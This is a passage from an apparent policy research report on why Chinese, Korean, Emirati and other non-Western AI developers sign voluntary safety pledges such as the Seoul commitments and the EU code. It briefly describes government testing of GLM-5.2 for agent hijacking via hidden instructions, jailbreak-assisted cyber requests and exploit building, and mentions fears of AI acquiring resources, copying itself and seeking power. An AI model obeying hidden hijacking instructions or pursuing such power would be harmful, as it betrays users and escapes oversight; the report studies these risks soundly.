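Chinese open-weight models have many foreign users. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for US developers. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the site. That month, 63% of new models adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the basis for its flagship language model.

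Developers earn nothing directly from downloads, but they hope to steer some of these users towards paid products. Foreign distrust matters more for those products, because customers of a Chinese company's app or online service hand over data that may end up in China. Customers who run the same model on their own computers largely avoid this problem.

Some governments have restricted Chinese AI services. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after finding the company's answers to its questions inadequate. In February Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, and South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of its app for about two months. These measures concerned personal data and national security, while the Seoul commitments deal mainly with other matters, such as thresholds for severe risks.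 A framework on biological weapons, for example, would not have answered the Italian authority's questions. A developer might still hope that a general reputation for responsibility makes such measures less likely.

Foreign investors also gain influence over developers that list their shares. Zhipu, the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed a day later. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments about twenty months before its listing, and MiniMax eleven months before. The timing is consistent with wanting to look respectable to investors, but the companies may have had other reasons to sign.

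Zhipu's later rise in value counts against the idea that investors insist on safety documents. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, puts the company's value at $7 billion when it listed and $65 billion on 17 July 2026, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. In early June, the Future of Life Institute still recorded no published safety framework from Zhipu. Investors were presumably paying for growth, since revenue had doubled every year since 2022, but the lack of a framework did not deter them. At that valuation, Zhipu can hardly claim that it lacks the means to write one. It also plans to list in Shanghai, where foreign approval should matter less.

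### The EU code as a test

The European Union offers a better test of the market-access explanation, because its AI code of practice comes with a definite reward. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary way to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

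Companies that sign the code can demonstrate compliance by following it, and the Commission promises that this will involve less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The code demands more than the Seoul commitments do. Under the safety chapter, for example, a developer must report a serious incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and must also describe in a report how it intends its model to behave.

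Kroet (2025) counted about 26 signatories the day before the duties began. The Commission's September 2026 list had 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. Comparing that list with the Seoul signatories shows a clear split.

| Seoul signatories | Number | Signed the whole EU code | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 13 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
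| Non-Western | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

No major developer from China, South Korea, Japan or the Gulf is on the EU's list of signatories to the code. Meta openly declined to sign, but the Future of Life Institute found no public stance from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba, so their reasons for not signing can only be inferred.

Developers that stayed out of the EU code may have little to lose. The AI Act exempts open-weight models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, and a developer whose users download its models for free has few European sales to protect. The code's requirements may also have put them off. Zhipu had not written the framework it promised at Seoul, and the code would have required it to write one and let a regulator read it. Companies may also comply with the law in other ways, as the Commission allows, or wait to see how strictly it enforces the rules.

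A second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026 (European Commission, 2026). They include Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, and NTT, the Japanese telecoms group, but none of the seven non-Western Seoul signatories. Lenovo's signature suggests that a Chinese company will sign a European code when it sells to European customers and the promise suits its business. But Samsung, which sells phones across Europe, signed neither code.

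These results weaken the claim that non-Western developers sign safety pledges to get into foreign markets. All seven signed the pledge that offered only good publicity, and none signed the one that offered a legal advantage in a rich market. They may have wanted to look responsible without giving up much, but the results are also consistent with the first mechanism, imitation.

### Outside tests

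Developers of open-weight models cannot control who examines their products. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own servers, so they did not need Zhipu's permission or help. Zhipu had released no results of its own on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

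In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads, so that the agent works for the attacker. CAISI tried the best of 31 publicly known attacks in each of its scenarios. It also tested whether the model would help with cyberattacks and answer sensitive questions in biology. The last column of the table shows who would mainly suffer if the model failed the test, a question CAISI did not consider.

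| What CAISI tested | Result for GLM-5.2 | Who mainly suffers from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | No publicly known attack worked; it probably resists hijacking better than other open-weight models | The user |
| Openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most of them, even when testers used a known jailbreak | Other people |
| Building working attacks on software | No refusals in ten tasks | Other people |
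| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than US models, less often than other Chinese ones | Other people |

Zhipu had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI ran its own private test and found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

Such tests raise q for any weakness that shows up in the model itself, but they reveal much less about the developer's conduct. CAISI could establish that GLM-5.2 helps with software exploits, but not whether Zhipu had looked for this before release or had set a threshold at which it would stop. A safety framework covers both matters. CAISI also noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals altogether, so the test results understate how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. Some buyers may also discount the findings because CAISI is part of the US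 government and Zhipu's main foreign rivals are American.

### What the explanation predicts

If developers sign safety commitments to please foreign buyers, they are likely to keep the promises that buyers can check, such as publishing a framework, and to neglect the ones that buyers cannot see, such as staffing a safety team or running a test that might delay a release.

The language and timing of a company's safety documents are also clues to their intended audience. A company seeking foreign acceptance would probably publish them in English first, or only in English, and time them for summits and funding rounds. If its home government were the main audience, the Chinese or Korean version would probably come first and use official vocabulary.

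Buyers also care more about risks that affect them directly. The customers in Christmann and Taylor's study had good reason to monitor quality, because faulty parts caused them trouble. A company that uses an AI agent has a similar reason to care whether the agent can be hijacked, but much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, because that harm would fall on other people. Market pressure should therefore produce models that protect their users better than the public.

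GLM-5.2 partly fits this pattern. It resisted hijacking well but did badly on biology and software exploits. It refused most openly malicious requests, but those refusals don't make it less useful to buyers. Results from a single model are not enough to establish why its developer chose its priorities, and resistance to hijacking may simply improve as models become more capable.

DeepSeek, which is not a signatory, provides some support for this explanation. It published a 12-page safety report alongside its peer-reviewed paper on the R1 model, which appeared in *Nature* months after the model's release. The report gave safety evidence to a foreign audience whose approval the company wanted.

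### Users who ask for nothing

The main problem with this explanation is that most people who use free open-weight models ask for no safety evidence. They can download a model without signing a contract or contacting its developer. Meinhardt and colleagues found that users seemed to choose Chinese models for their cost, performance on particular tasks and ease of running on existing equipment. Many users, especially businesses, adopted them despite the possibility of political censorship, which affects users more directly than a missing safety framework would.

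GLM-5.2 won praise in Silicon Valley for its capabilities within a week of its release, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported. At that point, CAISI had not finished its tests and Zhipu had published no safeguard results.

Alibaba and DeepSeek made the Chinese models with the widest reach abroad, and neither signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu signed but gained little from it in the Future of Life Institute's index, where it averaged 0.88 out of 4.3 against Alibaba's 0.87. The index also lists Zhipu's missing framework as an unmet commitment, while it marks Alibaba only as a company that did not sign.

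Some foreign customers ask questions before they buy, particularly governments, banks and large companies that want a supplier to host the model and take responsibility for it. A pledge might help persuade them, and a lesser-known developer has more to gain from that than Alibaba, which already sells cloud services abroad. Zhipu seems to care what foreign critics think, since it was the only one of the three Chinese developers in the index to answer the institute's survey. But none of the seven signed the code designed to reassure business and government customers in Europe.

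## Governments using company pledges in diplomacy

A safety pledge can be useful to a company's home government even if customers ignore it. Officials negotiate with other states over who sets the rules for advanced AI, and they can make their case more easily if companies at home have already promised to behave responsibly. On this explanation, the managers of Zhipu, Naver or G42 signed partly because officials in Beijing, Seoul or Abu Dhabi wanted them to, or because the managers guessed that officials did.

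### What governments gain

The most practical gain for governments is a say in international AI rules. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, counted ten jurisdictions with such a body by February 2025. These institutes compare testing methods. A government with no institute and no pledges from its companies has little to contribute, so the others can easily leave it out.

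Governments also want to look responsible, especially when they host summits. At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced voluntary company commitments and said they put India at the forefront of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, concluded in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that the declaration governments adopted at the same summit had raised India's standing in debates on AI governance.

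Rivalry with the United States gives China another reason to use company pledges in diplomacy. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation with provisional headquarters in the city, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the 2026 conference. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comment from Stanford, described that conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development. That pitch is more believable when Chinese companies have safety commitments of their own.

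### How officials get companies to sign

Some governments ask companies directly for safety commitments. The British and South Korean governments collected the Seoul signatures themselves, Computer Weekly reported. A summit host can offer managers a place alongside national leaders and the heads of the best-known AI companies, which a small developer would struggle to get otherwise.

Chinese officials can also work through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, is its secretariat. According to Singer, the alliance produced recommendations and a joint self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later became the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.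 A company that signs one of the alliance's pledges may therefore get early notice of binding rules, and perhaps some influence over them.

Regulators can also grant or withhold approvals that companies need. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could sway public opinion in China have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, as Zhang and colleagues explain. A company that needs this approval has good reason to go along with a pledge that a ministry supports. But the pressure has limits. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign the alliance's safety pledge in 2024 or join it in 2025, and it still became one of China's leading developers.

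### The Chinese industry commitments

CAICT announced the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. The seventeen signatories are Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine), DeepSeek, Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, and two state-owned telephone operators, China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI arm).

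This list includes the large companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments and all three Chinese companies that did. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments first, when no domestic text existed. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the domestic text first and the Seoul commitments two months later, after a ministry's think tank had shown that such promises were acceptable.

Singer found similar and in places identical wording in the two texts, and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. Comparing the clauses shows where the Chinese text departs from the Seoul one.

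| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Risk management throughout development and deployment; red-teaming before each release or update |
| Limits | Thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | "Realistic safety risk baselines", which the company defines |
| Crossing a limit | A plan set out in advance; in the extreme case, no development or deployment | No provision |
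| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities and limitations, with no deadline |
| Responsibility | Staff and resources for the job | A designated leader and specialised teams |
| Outside scrutiny | An account of the part outsiders play, if any | Oversight by "all stakeholders", with no procedure |
| Security | Protection for unreleased model weights | Encryption, access controls, defences against poisoned training data, regular penetration tests |
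| Open release | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |

The Chinese text is more demanding on data and infrastructure but much less demanding on severe risks. The signatories did not promise to do anything in particular when a model fails to meet the baseline. They also agreed to focus their tests of large models on general reasoning and on uses such as education, healthcare, finance and law, where a faulty model would mostly harm the people using it. The text does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks.

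Singer suggests an economic reason for leaving out the red lines. The Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its crackdown on technology companies in the Covid years, and a promise to stop development could have looked like over-regulation. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that the alliance wanted seventeen very different companies to sign, and a promise to stop would have been the hardest commitment for them to accept.

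Singer sees a domestic copy of a foreign text as part of a familiar pattern. Chinese officials tend to launch their own version of an idea, in the Communist Party's vocabulary, before or alongside joining the international one. An idea with Chinese roots is easier to defend in Beijing than a foreign one. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

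### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

On 7 February 2025, the British government added the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI to the Seoul list. Within days, at an official side event of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its backers described as China's version of an AI safety institute.

The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer and his co-authors drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that its main function was to represent China in international discussions. It appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Several member institutions test models, but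 the association showed few signs of taking on domestic work.

The choice of languages also suggests a foreign audience. Singer and colleagues found the association's website only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses them. The document that its backers circulated in Paris also differs between languages. The English version urges scientists and governments to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks, while the Chinese version mentions only early warning about such systems. Some of this may be loose translation, but in each case the English is closer to what foreign safety researchers would like to read.

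It is less clear how closely the government directs the association. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and the association's most prominent advocate, wrote that it had government support. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under China's main economic planning agency, said the same in public in July 2025. Concordia AI described his statement as the first official confirmation.

The two additions to the Seoul list look less like the work of the Chinese state. The British government published them, and its technology ministry did not answer MLex's questions about them. If Beijing had wanted a show of commitment in Paris, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent would have been the obvious candidates, since they had accepted a similar text two months earlier. Singer had hoped more Chinese companies would sign in Paris, but only two fairly small ones did, and the diplomatic attention went to the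 association. Beijing seems more likely to have tolerated these signatures than to have arranged them.

### The July 2025 revision

The association reissued the industry pledge on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five commitments. The sixth, which had covered research on frontier safety, now includes a promise to assess how people might abuse advanced AI and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. The document adds a seventh, on taking part in international dialogue and sharing good practice. Despite its title, it is a joint pledge and not a safety framework.

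Concordia AI noted that the new sixth commitment does not define frontier risks, and that the drafters had dropped its earlier references to agents and to embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). A new website listed five more signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is known mainly for its language models. The website also had summaries of 43 practices that signatories were using to carry out the pledge, but Concordia AI found the summaries generic, with little about what any single company did.

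CAICT was unusually open about the diplomatic value of the commitments. In its notice announcing the revision, it wrote that foreign participants at the conference had highly praised China's promotion of voluntary safety commitments among its leading AI companies. It described the new text as evidence that Chinese industry was willing to work with the rest of the world, and said it would press for implementation through disclosure, testing and verification. The English preamble again differs from the Chinese, describing self-discipline as a key to winning the trust of "the international community" rather than the trust of society.

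This evidence shows that the people who convened the pledge had a foreign audience in mind and publicly counted that audience's approval as one of the pledge's results, though the signatories may still have been sincere.

### Two readings of the convergence

Singer and his co-authors are fairly hopeful about the association. They write that it gives the Communist Party's leaders a "passport to important conversations" about AI, and gives the scientists and former officials who built it a platform for concerns about catastrophic risk that many of them held long before it was useful to do so. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if people did nothing about powerful AI, "we are going to be eliminated". On this reading, the diplomatic motive gets the experts a hearing, which they then use to influence policy at home. Singer and his co-authors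 point to a Politburo session in April 2025 whose official summary warned of unprecedented risks from AI and called for technical monitoring and emergency response systems.

The same authors were more sceptical a few months later. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* stresses the association's lack of resources and describes frontier safety as a lower priority than AI development and economic growth. It reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and describes DeepSeek's absence from the "second round" of the Chinese pledge as conspicuous.

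DeepSeek's absence from the second round is weak evidence. Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the original seventeen, which included DeepSeek. If the second round was an update by the organisers and not a fresh signing, a company's absence from it means little. The missing Seoul frameworks are better evidence.

Both readings rest on nearly the same facts but lead to different predictions, and the hopeful one can be tested against later events. The alliance's pledges of 2019 and 2020 became regulation within a few years. If the 2024 pledge follows the same path, its vague promises on frontier risk should become requirements that companies must meet whatever their reasons for signing. If the pledge is mainly for show abroad, there is no particular reason to expect this.

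### Korea, the Emirates, India and Japan

If home governments prompt companies to sign safety pledges, the signatures should cluster by country and by summit. A count of the main pledges partly supports this explanation.

| Pledge | Convener | Non-Western signatories from the convening country | Other non-Western signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Britain and South Korea | Naver, Samsung | Zhipu, G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
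| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | China's industry alliance | All 17 | None |
| Additions to the Seoul list, February 2025 | Britain | None | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | India | Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Soket | None named |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | France | None | Sakana AI, on one of two official lists |

Excluding the Chinese pledge, which only Chinese companies signed, six of the twelve non-Western signatures came from companies in the host country. That is a high share, given how few countries have hosted. The other six need a different explanation, or at least one in which the home government played a less direct role.

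South Korea is the clearest case of a summit host bringing in its own companies, Naver and Samsung. Only Naver had published a framework by December 2025. The government and the summit were the same for both companies, so they cannot explain the difference. Language models are more central to Naver's business, so the framework was probably easier for it to write and more relevant to its work.

Both Emirati signatories have strong ties to the state. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council. When G42 signed, its chairman was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. Yet only G42 published a framework. State control was evidently not enough to secure adherence, and G42 also had to consider its agreement with Microsoft and the US government's attention.

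Indian developers have so far promised what interested their own government, which as host wrote the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to suit itself. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names four Indian signatories: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* lists the foreign signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere. All of them agreed to help measure how people use AI in the economy, through anonymised data, and to improve the evaluation of models across languages and cultures. Unlike the Seoul text, the commitments do not deal with severe risks.

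Japan had its own forum, the Hiroshima process, which it started while chairing the G7 in 2023 and which produced the group's code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a tool for reporting on that code on the same day that MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list. Large Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC and Fujitsu took part from the start. None of them signed at Seoul and, like the Indian companies, they joined the initiative their own government had championed.

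The Paris Call is the most recent of these pledges, and non-Western companies are almost absent from it. President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video on 9 November 2026, and the resulting declaration cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. The developers' promises include mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names ten companies, of which only Sakana AI of Tokyo is non-Western. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine and omitted Sakana AI.

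The governments listed also differ between the two versions. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone appear only on the Dutch list, while Sakana AI, a Japanese company, appears only on the other. The mismatch may just be clerical, since the declaration stayed open to new endorsements. The seven non-Western companies on the Seoul list are missing from both versions, as are their governments, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, pointed out that the United States, Google and Meta had not signed either.

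### Dependence and monitoring

Research on an older kind of corporate promise in China helps separate the decision to sign from the decision to adhere. In *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China*, Christopher Marquis and Cuili Qian (2014) studied which of about 1,600 listed Chinese companies issued social responsibility reports between 2006 and 2009, and which reports were substantive rather than just symbolic. By then, the government had signalled that it wanted companies to take social responsibility seriously.

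Companies that depended more on the government were more likely to issue a report. One sign of dependence was an executive with a seat on a political council. How substantive the reports were depended on how likely the government was to monitor the company, which Marquis and Qian judged partly by the company's ties to the bureaucracy and by how well developed the regional government's institutions were. Companies that expected close monitoring took more care that their reports matched what they did.

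In the adherence inequality, dependence raises L and monitoring raises q. Dependence without monitoring therefore produces signatures but little adherence. If the result carries over to AI, Chinese developers would probably sign the commitments officials ask them to sign, but fully carry out only the parts officials check.

Zhang and colleagues say the binding rules on Chinese developers mainly target content and security harms, not catastrophes. A national standard of April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, including content safety, discrimination and individual rights. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to build a safety benchmark that would also cover 31 risks. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness,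 fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, which do not include biological weapons.

If the government-diplomacy explanation is right, a Chinese signatory should test its models thoroughly for problems that could lose it its licence to operate, publish little about severe risks, and write no Seoul-style framework unless a Chinese regulator asks for one. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had published no such framework by December 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. It is also consistent with companies making the promise lightly and then neglecting it, so a better test is whether they change their conduct when Chinese rules change.

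Some of the monitoring has begun to cover misuse close to the kind the Seoul text addresses. In November 2025, CAICT, a Chinese institute, reported on tests of fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often a non-professional could get complete attack code from the models. CAICT did the testing independently of the Seoul text.

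### Autumn 2026

The events of September 2026 show that the Chinese government treats a safety idea differently depending on who proposes it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the advance of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. The proposal came from American executives, not the US government, and President Trump played it down the next day, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

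In his essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. He also wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. On 14 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In the remarks Xinhua quoted, he did not deny that advanced AI is dangerous.

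Doing so would have been awkward. On the same day, at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, the government issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which gives national guidance on AI risks and recommended measures. Version 3.0 focuses on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and on the safety of open-source models and supply chains. It is unlikely to have been a reply to Amodei's essay, published two days earlier, because the previous versions had also come out in September.

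The standards committee TC260 had already raised the concern of losing control of AI in the 2024 version, writing that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It added a principle of preventing loss of control in 2025. The framework also had a stated diplomatic purpose from the start. According to *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, TC260 drew it up to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative.

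The foreign ministry's rebuke and the new framework are consistent if the Chinese government objects less to concern about AI risks than to Americans deciding how to address them. The Straits Times journalist Lim Min Zhang (2026) similarly argued in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal role in setting AI standards. This supports the diplomatic explanation for China's domestic pledge. It gives less support to that explanation for Zhipu's signature in Seoul, because the Chinese company signed a British and Korean text before any domestic alternative existed.

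Chinese officials may want to be seen to lead on AI safety and also believe that the danger is serious, and these motives lead to much the same documents. But a government that cared only about its image abroad would not need to tell its own industry, in Chinese, that AI might one day escape human control.

How far the framework binds the companies matters more to them. Version 3.0 is not mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. In May 2026, the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued more specific guidelines, which tell developers of agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. If adherence follows domestic rules, Chinese companies are likely to build controls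 on agents well before they publish thresholds for biological weapons.

A general AI law would be a stronger test, but China has only announced preparations for one. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. He was addressing diplomats, and research into a law is some way from a draft. Zhang and colleagues have recommended that Chinese regulators require developers to evaluate catastrophic risks and maintain policies similar to the frameworks promised at Seoul. If the law includes such a duty, Zhipu will have to write for Chinese regulators the framework it promised in 2024 to publish.

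## Conditions attached to chips and partnerships

A foreign government can also make demands of a developer if it controls something the developer needs. The United States can do this because American companies design most of the advanced chips used to train AI models, and US export controls still apply after the chips leave the country. US companies that sell chips or cloud computing can also set their own terms by contract. If safety commitments are among the terms, a developer may make them to get the chips, whatever its managers think about AI risk.

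### How access becomes a bargain

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, can attach conditions to a licence. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS on a research visit in late 2024, lists some that applied to G42, including inspections, computer security monitoring, record-keeping, restrictions on dealing with blacklisted companies, and a duty to notify the bureau of any breach. A US exporter that holds such a licence can pass the conditions on to its foreign partner by contract. If the partner breaks them, the exporter may lose its own licences, so it has good reason to monitor the partner.

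Companies that signed the Seoul commitments made a promise to the public, which has no right to enter a data centre or claim damages. A company that accepts conditions on chips makes its promise to a supplier or government that can inspect it, fine it or stop deliveries. This raises both q and L in the adherence inequality, but only for what the supplier or government checks.

### G42's ties to China

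G42 is the best case for this explanation because it wanted American technology and many people in Washington distrusted it. According to CSIS, US national security officials criticised its portfolio companies' links to Chinese military and intelligence firms, as well as the past affiliations of its chief executive, Peng Xiao. G42 had also reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, an Emirati company that had carried out hacking and mass surveillance for the state.

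G42 began to distance itself from China before it had a deal to protect. A company representative told CSIS that it had sold its stakes in the Chinese technology companies ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. The next month Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." G42 also scrapped Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, which a representative valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched the Huawei equipment being removed.

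G42's share sales are less convincing evidence of a break with China than its scrapped hardware. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed oversees both companies, and CSIS concluded that the transfer was more a reorganisation than a true divestment. A G42 representative admitted that the hardware had lost a sizable part of its value by the time the company threw it out, but replacing it still cost money that a company planning to keep working with Huawei would not have spent.

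### The agreement of April 2024

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The investment came with a binding contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The only parties are the two companies, which drew it up in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

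Neither company has released the text. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for a Georgetown University research centre, Chavez (2025) pieced together its contents from public sources. The companies must comply with US export control law, raise their security standards and keep Microsoft's technology from being diverted to others. A joint committee is meant to meet every quarter to review how well they are meeting these requirements.

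Microsoft executives gave Reuters more detail in a May 2024 interview, which Free Malaysia Today ran as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. G42 has to check who its customers are and must not let Chinese firms use Microsoft's technology to train AI models. Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not depend on the UAE's courts and could seize G42's assets in many countries. CSIS adds that the deal reportedly bans G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and requires Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or militaries.

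The US government's part was less formal. Each company gave assurances to its own government, but Washington and Abu Dhabi did not yet have a direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology. Smith called the Commerce Department's provisions "informal" and said it was pretty clear whether the commerce secretary approved of something. The department's main leverage over G42 was its power to refuse to license the chips.

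Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, told Reuters that G42 had made a strategic commercial decision to work with US companies on advanced technology, and that to do so it would have to meet the requirements of its partners and of export controls. Few managers at signatory companies have stated a motive so directly, though he was talking about technology transfers, not the Seoul commitments.

The agreement appears to cover only the computing environments that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres. Chavez thinks that G42 projects based on other companies' technology fall outside it. G42 developed Jais, its Arabic language model, with the US chip company Cerebras, so the agreement may not apply to developing and testing models, which is what the Seoul commitments are about.

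### From Seoul to a safety framework

G42 signed the Seoul commitments about a month after it announced the agreement. Its trustworthiness was then in dispute in Washington. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, told Reuters that month that he was concerned about Chinese espionage and that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing. Signing a pledge on severe risks did not address that concern, but it put G42 beside Microsoft, Google and OpenAI on a list that the British and South Korean governments had endorsed.

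G42 (2025) announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. It presented the document as fulfilling the Seoul commitments and credited METR and SaferAI, another non-profit that works on AI risk, with helping shape it.

The framework sets thresholds for two kinds of dangerous ability. According to the passages METR quotes, a model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or if it makes new and much more damaging ones easier to design. The cybersecurity threshold concerns models that could automate powerful attacks capable of critical damage. G42's press release also mentions risks from autonomous decision-making, but G42's summary of the framework lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition.

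G42 is supposed to apply stricter safeguards as a model's risk rises, using two four-level scales. One scale covers misuse by the model's users. At its second level, G42 monitors use in real time and filters prompts, and at the third it also red-teams the model and releases it in phases. The other scale covers theft of the model's weights. A model at the lowest security level may be suitable for open release, while the third level requires encryption and approval from several people for access.

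On paper, G42's framework is one of the more complete. METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks published by December 2025, including conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, and tests that bring out a model's full abilities. G42's had all nine, as did those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's had five. Naver had less need to impress officials in Washington, because South Korea is a close US ally whose companies don't face the same chip licensing. But G42 also had help from METR, which may be enough to explain why its framework matches METR's list.

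### What G42 owed and what it volunteered

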